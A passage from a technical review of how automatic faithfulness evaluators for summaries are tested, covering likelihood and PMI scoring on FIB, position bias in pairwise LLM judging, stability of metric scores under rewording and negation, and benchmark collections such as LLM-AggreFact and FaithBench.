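With average PMI, BLOOM preferred the faithful summary in 72.4% of the XSum pairs, but in only 9.6% of pairs (9.2% in the paper's detailed results) when the unfaithful summary was text copied from the article. The other models showed the same contrast. Model size made little difference on XSum. The BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 68.8%, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, scored highest at 75.4%.

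These numbers are hard to interpret alone because they depend heavily on the scoring rule. Tam and colleagues also ran a control that compared the published summary with another faithful one from the same kinds of systems. The table shows how often BLOOM preferred the published summary, after any edits.

| Alternative summary | Total log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood | Total PMI | Average PMI |
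|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, unfaithful | 48.6% | 32.1% | 59.3% | 72.4% |
| XSum, faithful | 24.5% | 24.3% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| CNN/DM, copied and unfaithful | 16.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| CNN/DM, copied and faithful | 16.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% |

On XSum, BLOOM rejected unfaithful alternatives more often than faithful ones under all four rules, by 8 to 26 points. Part of that gap could come from weak systems, which write more unfaithful summaries and also worse prose. But the gap remains within each of the seven systems, at 14 to 36 points with average PMI. The gap is better evidence than the 72.4% that a model responds to faithfulness, because the control removes any general preference for human or machine writing.

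Even so, the response may be fairly shallow. A word that the article doesn't make more likely adds nothing to the PMI, so a summary with outside material tends to score lower. The score could therefore be a more refined measure of word overlap, good at detecting extrinsic errors but worse at detecting intrinsic ones.

The choice of rule also affects what can be concluded about the model's own writing. If BLOOM wrote summaries by sampling, the total log-likelihood would determine its chance of producing each summary. That total was higher for the faithful summary in 48.6% of pairs, about chance. A model can contain information about which summary fits the article and still be as likely to write the other one.

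On CNN/DM, BLOOM preferred copied text to the published summary about nine times out of ten, whether or not the copied text was faithful. PMI makes this preference nearly inevitable because words that the model has just read in the same order are very easy to predict. A copied sentence might average −0.5 with the article and −6 without it, giving it a score of 5.5, higher than the scores of both summaries of the prize article.

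Tam and colleagues suggest that plain log-likelihood does better on copied text (16.6%) because it is less biased towards copying than PMI is. That explanation doesn't fit the table well, because average log-likelihood differs from plain log-likelihood only in dividing by length, yet it does worst, at 1.8%. More likely, plain log-likelihood does better because the copied summaries are longer, which lowers their total.

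Faithfulness did slightly affect the choices of T0 and FLAN-T5, two model families trained on these news collections. T0-3B preferred the published summary in 17.7% of pairs when the copied text was unfaithful and in 7.0% when it was faithful.

### How a copied sentence can be unfaithful

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) showed in *Extractive is not Faithful* that a sentence copied from an article can be unfaithful to it when taken out of context. They had annotators check 1,600 summaries of 100 articles, produced by 16 systems that summarize by copying text, and found at least one problem in 484 of the summaries (30.3%).

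| Problem | Summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar word points to the wrong thing | 63 | "That's why" follows a sentence that is not the reason |
| A pronoun or similar word points to nothing clear | 247 | "He eats an apple", when the article mentions two men |
| Two fragments join into a false claim | 18 | 200 climbers "have died" and "to clean up the trash" |
| A connecting word has lost its context | 171 | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
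| The selection misleads in some other way | 79 | Readers could think the wrong people won an eating contest |

Several of the examples come from one article about Mount Everest. It says that most climbers fail to reach the top, that they leave their rubbish behind, and that this is why an Indian army team plans to clean up. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the cleanup but skipped the one about rubbish, so its summary implies that the team is going because most climbers fail.

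Only the first and third kinds of problem make a summary say something that doesn't follow from the article. Zhang and colleagues count summaries with dangling pronouns, lost context or a misleading selection as entailed by the article, though unfaithful in a broader sense. Tam and colleagues took the labels for FIB's copied summaries from this study. At most 81 of the study's 1,600 summaries have a problem of the first or third kind, so at least 376 of FIB's 457 copied distractors are ambiguous or misleading but not false. Most of these would arguably count as faithful under Tam and colleagues' own definition.

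The score of 9.6% is therefore good evidence that likelihood scores favour copying, but weak evidence that BLOOM favours false statements. Favouring copying would still be a problem whenever a copied sentence is false in its new context, as some of FIB's are. In one summary, a passenger named Oliver Minatel says he felt something around his neck on a flight, and in the next sentence "the man" keeps trying to leave his seat. In the article, "the man" is the stranger who attacked Minatel, but in the summary he seems to be Minatel.

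### Easy and hard distractors

Tam and colleagues also kept the faithful XSum summaries and changed where the unfaithful ones came from. Besides the systems' own errors, they tried:

- **Masked-model rewrites.** A program hides 80% of the names and similar phrases in the article and 60% of those in the summary, and a model fills in the summary's gaps. It might replace Peveril Point with the Grand Canyon.
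- **FactCC edits**, the rule-made swaps and negations.
- **Flawed references**, meaning the published summaries before the researchers corrected them.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the faithful summary. T0 is an 11-billion-parameter model whose training included XSum.

| Source of the unfaithful summary | BLOOM, average PMI | BLOOM, average log-likelihood | T0, average PMI |
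|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-model rewrites | 88.1% | 73.1% | 83.9% |
| Flawed references | 84.9% | 26.5% | 29.6% |
| FactCC edits | 75.1% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| Summarisation systems | 72.4% | 32.1% | 46.6% |

The rewrites were the easiest for BLOOM with average PMI. Tam and colleagues report that all 23 models scored 85% to 100% over both news collections, though their detailed results go down to 83%. Scores also depend on the quality of the rewriting model. BLOOM scored 95.0% on rewrites by BART-base and 79.6% on those by T5-base.

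FactCC's edits show how much fluency can contribute to a score. BLOOM detected 97.8% of them by average log-likelihood, but only 75.1% once the researchers subtracted the likelihood of the summary alone. Many of the edits are awkward sentences to which any language model would assign a low probability, with or without an article. The drop was largest for swapped dates, from 98.2% to 60.0%, and for swapped pronouns, from 100% to 66.5%. Many of these swaps leave a fairly normal sentence that can be recognized as wrong only by comparing it with the article, so the lower figures are a better measure of whether BLOOM used the article.

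Models disagreed most on the flawed references. Most preferred the corrected version, but T0 preferred the uncorrected one about 70% of the time. Tam and colleagues suspect that T0 and FLAN-T5 did worse on XSum because both had learned from its published summaries, many of which are unfaithful. A test built on a public collection can penalise a model in this way for having learned that collection well.

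Better summarisation systems may make errors that are harder to reject. With average PMI, BLOOM scored 92.7% against errors by a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters, but 59.6% against errors by PEGASUS, a model designed for summarisation. FIB's overall figure of 72.4% therefore depends on which seven systems the researchers chose.

Models usually did worst when the unfaithful summary was one they had generated themselves. Tam and colleagues had each of the seven systems score unfaithful summaries from all seven. When tested on their own, the systems preferred the faithful summary between 16.6% and 52.8% of the time, and five of the seven did worse on their own than on any other system's. The exceptions were the small BLOOM model and distil-PEGASUS, a compressed version of PEGASUS that did marginally worse on the full model's unfaithful summaries than on its own.

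This result follows partly from how the systems wrote their summaries. They chose the most probable next token at every step, so they were bound to assign the summaries high probability. None of them gave the faithful summary a higher average log-likelihood than its own error in more than 0.4% of pairs. Even so, a system that picks among its own candidate summaries by likelihood will tend to keep its mistakes. PEGASUS scored 22.8% on its own errors but 72.4% on those of BART-base, which supports the part of Chan and colleagues' plan that uses a separate model for rescoring.

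### Asking a model to choose

Likelihood scoring requires the probability of every token, which the companies behind commercial models often don't provide. The alternative is to show a model both summaries and ask it to choose one. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) asked open models of up to 13 billion parameters which of two summaries was "more consistent", then asked the same about three other qualities, such as fluency. They used SummEval, which contains 100 articles, 16 machine-written summaries of each article, and human ratings of every summary.

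The models agreed more closely with human ratings when they compared two summaries than when they rated each one separately. With separate ratings from 1 to 10, the best rank correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.20. With paired comparisons, most models with at least 3 billion parameters reached correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 across the four qualities.

A model shown two summaries together must read one of them first, and many models favour the first or the second whatever it contains. This is called position bias, and likelihood scoring avoids it. Researchers usually check for it by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. Liusie and colleagues measure the bias as the share of all answers that name the first summary, which should be 50% for an unbiased model when every pair appears in both orders.

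They also correct for the model's bias toward one position. Suppose a model gives the first summary a probability of 0.45 when the faithful one comes first, and 0.25 when the unfaithful one does. It chooses the second summary both times, so it is right once and wrong once. But it evidently favors the faithful summary, since it gives that one a higher probability in the same position. If the tester lowers the threshold for choosing the first summary from 0.5 to 0.35, the model is right in both orders. Over a whole test, the tester sets the threshold so that the model chooses the first summary half the time.

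Position bias persists in newer models, to very different degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a reversal test on SummEval with three models:

| Model | Chose the first summary in both orders | Chose the second in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

A model that always chose the second summary would score 50% if the order were random, but 0% or 100% if the order were fixed, depending on where the correct summary appeared. Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on Falke and colleagues' 373 items, and the prompt they print lists the correct summary first. If they kept that order throughout, position bias could have raised or lowered ChatGPT's score of 85.2%, so its narrow lead over the human score of 83.9% means little.

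A stricter rule counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the right summary in both orders. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule in *Blind to the Human Touch*, which tested nine models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model read an article and two summaries of about 100 words, one written by a human and one by a machine, and chose the better summary. If the model's choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. Larger models tended to favour the summary shown second, while smaller models tended to favour the first.

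Position bias was stronger when the two summaries had more words and phrases in common. This is a problem for faithfulness tests, because their designers often make the options as similar as possible to remove shortcuts. ChatGPT's success on the rental company example suggested that a changed fact is easy to find when the summaries are nearly identical. But a model that misses the change has little else to distinguish them and may choose by position. Showing the summaries in both orders is therefore especially important in tests that use single-error edits, or the plain faithful summary and its distractors from Chan and colleagues' design.

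Fang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the overlap between the two summaries affects the choice. The models rarely chose the human-written summary, and all but the smallest chose the machine-written one more often the less it resembled the human one. This result doesn't show whether the models favour summaries that copy the article, since the overlap is only between the summaries. It also doesn't measure faithfulness directly, because the prompt asked only for the "best" summary and the researchers didn't check which summaries contained errors.

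The finding still matters for tests like FIB and HaluEval, in which people wrote most or all of the faithful summaries and machines wrote the unfaithful ones. A model asked to choose between them might pick the unfaithful one because it favours machine-written prose.

Asking for a choice can also reverse the preference for copied text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries by a language model with summaries by four older programs that copy sentences. Three of the models chose the language model's summary in all 1,000 comparisons with each program. The fourth did the same for three of the programs, and chose the language model's summary in 970 of 1,000 comparisons with the other. When the two summaries were identical, the models declined to choose at least 97.6% of the time, so their answers did depend on the summaries.

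BLOOM's likelihood scores had favoured copied text about nine times out of ten. The two studies used different models and articles, but the contrast suggests that the preference for copying comes more from the scoring method than from language models in general. Neither preference is a judgement of faithfulness. Copied sentences are seldom false, so a model that rejects them 1,000 times out of 1,000 must be responding to something else, probably how well the summary reads.

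The two methods may share a bias. In its review of earlier work, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to choose favour text with low perplexity, which they can predict easily. That would help explain why models often prefer their own writing. It would also bring back the fault that PMI removes from likelihood scores, because an easily predicted summary could be chosen regardless of what the article says.

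Researchers now try to limit bias in their comparisons. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows six summaries at once to five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi), hides which system wrote each one, and shuffles the order separately for every article and model. It then averages the ratings, leaving out each model's rating of its own summary. These steps should remove most of the effect of position and of a model's tendency to favor its own summaries, but averaging can't remove a bias that all five models share, such as a general preference for machine-written prose.

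## Edits that change the wording and keep the facts

Unlike a single-error edit, the reworded faithful summary in Chan and colleagues' design changes the wording and keeps the facts, so an evaluator that compares facts should accept it as readily as the plain version. Let $M(d,s)$ be the score that an evaluator gives to a faithful summary $s$ of a source $d$. Two requirements follow:

$$\text{sensitivity:}\quad M(d, s_{\text{false}}) < M(d, s)$$

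$$\text{stability:}\quad M(d, s_{\text{reworded}}) \approx M(d, s)$$

An evaluator can easily meet either requirement alone, by giving every summary the same score to be perfectly stable or by lowering its score after any edit to be perfectly sensitive. *SIFT* (2026), which tests detectors of unfaithful reasoning rather than unfaithful summaries, therefore combines the two in a scaled harmonic mean. The plain harmonic mean of stability $a$ and sensitivity $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, so an evaluator that never changes its score gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it would get from an ordinary average.

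### Early tests

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions for a faithfulness evaluator:

- **Boundedness:** its scores lie between that of a random, unrelated summary and that of a human-written one.
- **Sensitivity:** its scores fall as a summary's errors increase.
- **Robustness:** this holds for every type of error.
- **Generality:** it also holds for different kinds of text.
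- **Human correlation:** its scores agree with human judgements.

None of the five requires scores to stay stable under harmless rewording. The researchers added one, two or three errors to human-written summaries and tracked the average scores of ten evaluators. On BBC news, wrong names and similar errors lowered the average BERTScore from 83.76 to 83.53 with one error, 83.36 with two and 83.21 with three. The average correlates almost perfectly with the number of errors, but one error lowers it by only 0.23 points, so any rewording that shifts the score by more than that would hide the error. On 250 machine-written BBC summaries, the correlation between BERTScore and the errors that people had marked was only −0.17.

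Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, tested both requirements. They began with 140 mistakes by FactCC, the evaluator that Kryściński and colleagues had trained on rule-made errors. The most common cause, at 31.4%, was a missing detail, which tended to make FactCC reject a faithful sentence. They then wrote rules for four kinds of edit:

- **Antonyms** replace a verb or adjective with its opposite, which makes a faithful sentence unfaithful.
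- **Pruning** deletes clauses and prepositional phrases, which should leave it faithful.
- **Number edits** come in both kinds. A harmless one turns "in 2019" into "two years before 2021".
- **Name edits** also come in both kinds. A harmless one shortens Isaiah Washington to Isaiah.

Applying each edit to six collections of sentences gave 24 test sets. The clearest comparisons use sentences that are certain to be faithful because they were copied from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The table shows how often six evaluators correctly classified these copies, edited copies, and sentences from the articles' human-written summaries. FEQA is Durmus and colleagues' question-answering evaluator, DAE checks the grammatical links between words, and the last three are ordinary entailment models.

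| Evaluator | Copies accepted | Pruned copies accepted | Human-written sentences accepted | Antonym versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 72.5% | 68.2% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| FEQA | 81.0% | 72.1% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| DAE | 67.0% | 69.4% | 77.7% | 34.8% |
| BERT | 76.5% | 79.9% | 77.1% | 28.5% |
| RoBERTa | 92.9% | 93.6% | 52.1% | 12.4% |
| ELECTRA | 79.7% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 26.3% |

Pruning had little effect, but human rewording cut acceptance by FactCC, FEQA and RoBERTa by 32 to 44 points. Some of those rejections may be correct, since published summaries can contain unsupported details. RoBERTa's excellent score on the copies is misleading because, as the last column shows, it accepted nearly everything that resembled the article, true or false. Averaging the first and last columns gives a balanced accuracy of 51% to 54% for all six evaluators, barely above chance.

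Some published comparisons need more careful interpretation. FEQA's accuracy on one collection drops from 91.6% to 4.2% after pruning, but 92% of the original sentences are unfaithful and all the pruned ones are meant to be faithful. An evaluator that labelled almost every sentence unfaithful would show the same drop even if pruning had no effect on its judgments.

Chen and colleagues also retrained FactCC. Adding human-written summaries and FactCC's usual corruptions of them to the training data raised its acceptance of such sentences from 54% to 78%, but lowered its detection of antonyms in them from 48% to 27%. When the training data also included the new rule-made edits, acceptance was 75% and antonym detection was 83%. However, the training and test edits came from the same rules, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those rules.

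### Surface features and hard items

Rule-based edits are crude, and evaluators have improved since 2021. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six newer ones: the question-answering evaluator QuestEval, the entailment evaluator SummaC-Conv, three models trained to score text (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), and GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate faithfulness.

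They first asked how far surface features alone can predict human labels. Their classifier is a small neural network that never sees the text, only six measurements of it: shared word pairs, shared names, similarity in meaning, the shares of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. It outputs a probability $p$ that the summary is faithful, and its confidence is $|p - 0.5|$. Ramprasad and Wallace used it to sort the test items:

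- **Easy:** the classifier is right, with a confidence in the top 80%.
- **Medium:** it is right with less confidence, or wrong with a confidence in the bottom 20%.
- **Hard:** it is wrong with more confidence than that.

All six evaluators did best on the easy items. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the others. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less but still did poorly on the hard items, whose surface features suggest the wrong answer, as those of adversarial summaries are meant to.

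Wrong labels could account for some of the drop. Suppose that 5% of the human labels are wrong and that the classifier matches the truth 70% of the time, regardless of whether the label is correct. About 11% of the items it seems to get wrong would be mislabelled, compared with 2% of those it seems to get right, so even a perfect evaluator would score lower on the hard items.

### Corrections compared with harmless rewrites

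Ramprasad and Wallace ran a more direct test on summaries that people had marked as unfaithful and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A GPT model also rewrote each unfaithful summary in eight ways meant to leave the facts alone: paraphrasing, substituting synonyms, simplifying sentences, narrowing the vocabulary, shortening, using negation, reordering sentences, and adding a sentence from the source. A good evaluator should score the corrected summary higher than the unfaithful one and barely change its score for the rewrites.

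Only GPT-4o-mini did this consistently. QuestEval's scores did not improve meaningfully after corrections. SummaC-Conv and the three trained models raised their scores a lot when the rewrite added an irrelevant source sentence, often as much as when it fixed the error. MiniCheck and UniEval also lowered their scores for negations that kept the meaning. One such edit changed a statement that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author "did not realize" it wasn't.

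The paper names GPT-4 as the rewriter in its main text but GPT-4o-mini in its appendix. If the appendix is right, GPT-4o-mini judged its own rewrites, which may make its judgments look more stable than they would be with wording from another source.

The experiment starts with unfaithful summaries, so it tests whether a bad summary stays bad after rewording, whereas Chan and colleagues test whether a good one stays good. A rewrite that shortens an unfaithful summary might drop the error, and a higher score would then be correct.

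### Raising a score with empty text

Phrases that add no information can also raise some metrics' scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries and used them to build the fragment "The document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document. Adding these phrases to a summary raised its scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting the error in the summary did. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

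The phrases scored even higher on their own, beating real summaries by over 0.2. This is partly reasonable, because an empty phrase makes no unsupported claim. The more serious problem is that the phrase hides an error in the sentence next to it. Ramprasad and Wallace print one example for each evaluator, chosen for effect, and these examples suggest how the errors get hidden. The last column is a new calculation.

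| Evaluator | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is the average of the two sentences' scores. A summary is only as faithful as its least faithful sentence, so taking the lowest score instead would stop the trick from working in these two cases, and MiniCheck's summary would stay at 0.005. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv gave more than the average, so something besides averaging must add to the phrase's effect on their scores.

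*Core* (2024) raises a similar concern about evaluators that measure what share of a text's claims are correct. A model could increase that share by stating the obvious or repeating itself.

### Altered sources and world knowledge

GPT-4o-mini did well in all these tests, but it could have reached its verdicts partly from general knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace checked this with ConflictBank, a collection that pairs claims from Wikipedia with false versions of them, and supplies an altered article to support each false version. Reversing the source reverses the right answer:

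| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | True | False | 0.2% of cases |
| Altered article | False | True | 3.1% of cases |

The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed when the article was false. World knowledge evidently influenced the scores, but Ramprasad and Wallace's conclusion that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge seems too strong. GPT-4o-mini ranked the wrong summary higher in only about one in 32 cases even when the article was false, whereas a model relying on world knowledge alone would have done so almost every time.

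Some of the increase may come from altered articles being harder to check, rather than from world knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that regenerating a passage to support a false claim can also change its sentence structure and where the evidence appears.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a study of how they grade answers to questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 points, depending on the questions and the type of swap, mostly because models rejected candidates that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points.

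Reasoning before answering seems to help some models. Qwen3-30B lost up to 49 points without its thinking mode and up to 14 with it. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 49 points to 66 on science questions with randomly swapped answers. When the swapped reference agreed with the model's prior knowledge, the losses almost disappeared, which is good evidence that prior knowledge caused them.

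Lee and colleagues caution that their results don't establish the same problem for summaries. The conflict in their test is also unusually obvious, since a random swap might name someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, with no article to make the claim plausible. GPT-5's small losses are encouraging, but the model has much less to read in this task than when it judges a summary.

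### Long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated all of the eight rewrites except the change of order on summaries of much longer sources. GPT-4o rewrote 711 human-written summaries: 260 of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 that answer questions using several computer science papers. The sources average between about 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

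Most evaluators can't process that much text at once, so a program finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and adds their neighbours to make short passages. Each summary sentence then gets its highest score against any passage, and the summary gets the average of those scores, as in Falke and colleagues' reranking formula.

MiniCheck could read up to 32,000 tokens, so it received the full document. The table gives average scores on the court judgments, where the edits had the largest effects. It omits one edit, narrowing the vocabulary, which changed only BARTScore by more than 0.01.

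| Evaluator | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Simpler sentences | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
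| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Rewording barely changed UniEval and MiniCheck scores, except for negation, which halved them. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, and synonyms alone more than halved BARTScore. Because rises and falls cancel out in these averages, Mujahid and colleagues also measured the average size of the change regardless of direction. They again found the largest changes on the judgments and the smallest on the scientific papers.

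They suggest that the scientific summaries are more stable because several papers repeat the same evidence. Length may also matter. The scientific summaries average 43 sentences and the legal ones 4, and an average over 43 sentences moves less when a few change.

Stable scores are also of little use if they are wrong. The original human-written summaries of the science fiction stories averaged only 0.13 on SummaC-ZS and 0.18 on AlignScore. The choice of source passages can affect scores more than the edits do. For example, adding two sentences on each side of a retrieved one raised AlignScore's average on the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64.

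The study does not test sensitivity, so an evaluator that always returned 0.8 would look ideal. The negation results are therefore especially important, because negation is the only edit that caused large drops in the two steadiest evaluators' scores.

### Negations that reversed the facts

Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "logically equivalent negations" and treated the drops in score as failures by the evaluators. Their printed example, from a summary about simulating fluids, suggests that the drops are not evaluator failures.

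| Original | Rewritten with negation | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations is computationally expensive | It is "not a computationally inexpensive process" | Yes |
| Neural solvers learn from observations, usually in large datasets | They "do not learn from observations", usually in small datasets | No |
| Ensuring reliable performance remains unsolved | Ensuring unreliable performance "remains solved" | No |

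Only the first edit is harmless. The other two reverse or garble the original, so an evaluator should score them lower.

The researchers' automatic check also suggests that some negations changed the meaning. An entailment model compared each rewritten sentence with the original summary and labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the collection. For the other six edits, the rate was at most about 5%. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate shows only that GPT-4o added negations as instructed, and that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict the original. But a negation that keeps the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", shouldn't be labelled a contradiction. The entailment model may have misread some double negatives, but the printed example suggests that not all of the contradictions it reported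 are mistakes.

On the scientific summaries, UniEval's average fell from 0.73 to 0.32, while AlignScore's went from 0.21 to 0.20. If many of the negated summaries are false, the ranking of the evaluators on this edit reverses, because UniEval detected the changes in meaning and AlignScore missed them. But the example from Ramprasad and Wallace keeps its meaning, so UniEval and MiniCheck may also handle negation poorly. Separating the two explanations would require a set of negations that people had checked.

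### Checking that a rewrite is harmless

The same doubt applies to all the edits, though less severely. Chen and colleagues had people examine 50 examples of each rule-made edit and found that 90% to 98% had the right label. The worst two, antonyms and pruning, each had 5 wrong labels out of 50, so their true error rates could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Pruning can fail when it deletes a condition, for example by turning "the vaccine works if patients take two doses" into "the vaccine works". The team left out synonyms because a simple swap can change a fact. Both later studies include them but rely on a language model to choose suitable ones.

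Ramprasad and Wallace read a sample of their rewrites and believe that errors are rare, but they give no error rate. Mujahid and colleagues had no human check. Their entailment model flags only contradictions, so it passes new details that the original summary neither supports nor rules out (extrinsic errors). It can also miss small distortions. In one original summary, the Greek defence minister acted on a draft ministerial decision that followed a proposal from an army board. In the simplified version, the draft came from the board. The model flagged only 0.2% of the simplified sentences in that collection, so it probably missed this one.

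*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter check. Its entailment model must find that the original $x$ implies the rewrite $x'$ and that the rewrite implies the original:

$$\min\big(P(x \Rightarrow x'),\; P(x' \Rightarrow x)\big) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The second condition catches rewrites that leave something out. Whether a faithfulness test needs it depends on the starting summary. If the source implies the original summary and the original implies the rewrite, then the source implies the rewrite too, and omissions do no harm. Mujahid and colleagues start from human-written summaries, so one direction would be enough for them if those summaries are faithful. Ramprasad and Wallace start from unfaithful ones, where an omission could remove the error, so they need both.

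Such a check can be no more accurate than its entailment model. If that model resembles the evaluators being tested, it may make the same mistakes they do and discard the rewrites that would have revealed those mistakes.

### Changing the order

Of these studies, only Ramprasad and Wallace's tests reordering directly. They had the GPT model rearrange a summary's sentences, but they mostly discuss negation and added sentences. Mujahid and colleagues cite that work as evidence that reordering can shift scores considerably, though their own edits do not include reordering. Chen and colleagues tested paraphrase and reordering only together, using the human-written summaries. Chan and colleagues' reworded summaries also combine the two.

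Reordering tests are also hard to interpret. The long-document method scores each sentence separately and averages the results, so sentence order cannot affect the score. An evaluator built this way passes every shuffling test, even when the new order makes the summary false, as moving the "that's why" sentence in the Everest example could. Only an evaluator that scores the summary as a whole can detect such a change or wrongly penalise a harmless one.

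## Errors in summaries that models really wrote

Most unfaithful summaries in the tests so far contain errors that a person or a program introduced on purpose. Other researchers collect text that models produced in response to ordinary requests and have people mark the mistakes. These collections contain the errors that an evaluator would encounter in practice, but researchers have less control over them, because topic, length and the amount of copying can all vary along with faithfulness.

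### How two collections were made

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) built LLM-AggreFact by merging ten existing datasets. It left out HaluEval and SummEdits because ChatGPT had written the errors in those sets on request. According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), RAGTruth later became the eleventh dataset and brought the test set to 29,320 claims. Each item has a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human label. Partly supported claims count as unsupported.

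| Dataset | Claims | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Sentences from summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Sentences from summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| RAGTruth | Sentences from news summaries, answers and business descriptions | 16,371 | |
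| WiCE | Wikipedia claims, written by people | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from search engines' answers | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from ChatGPT's answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Sentences from long answers | 1,911 | 41% |

Summaries make up less than half of this material. They come from the first four datasets, which supply 9% of the claims, and from part of RAGTruth. The public leaderboard gives every dataset equal weight, so WiCE, with 1% of the claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 56%. Some scores also depend on very few errors. AggreFact-CNN, for example, has only about 56 unfaithful summaries.

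*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains only summaries, selected for difficulty. The team started from summaries on Vectara's leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate. They took ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and ran five evaluators on the summaries. They called a summary "challenging" if the evaluators disagreed about it, and kept a passage only if at least seven of its ten summaries were challenging. After they removed passages containing stray captions, advertisements or contradictions, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained.

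Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked the doubtful words in each summary. They used "unwanted" for clear errors, "benign" for unsupported additions that a reader would accept as true or sensible, and "questionable" for cases where readers might reasonably disagree.

Twelve evaluators scored between 45% and 58% balanced accuracy on FaithBench. Five of them helped select the summaries, which partly explains their low scores. If five evaluators split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such items must be between 40% and 60%. But GPT-4-Turbo and the MiniCheck models, which took no part in the selection, scored only 50% to 58%, so the summaries seem to be hard for other evaluators too. The scores are weak evidence of how evaluators would do on a typical summary.

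### How inserted errors differ from real ones

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared intrinsic and extrinsic errors in 100 summaries of BBC articles by the summarisation system BART and 50 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by ten systems. Extrinsic errors made up 60% of BART's errors. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, most errors were intrinsic mistakes about events, which arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. One system wrote that two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

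FactCC's rules rarely produce an error like that, and nearly all the intrinsic event errors they do produce come from swapped pronouns.

Goyal and Durrett then trained several evaluators on different kinds of error. They created the errors with FactCC's rules and by taking the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely to contain a mistake than the best one. The table gives the range of accuracy across the evaluators. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

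| Training data | New artificial errors of the same kind | Real errors, CNN and Daily Mail | Real errors, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
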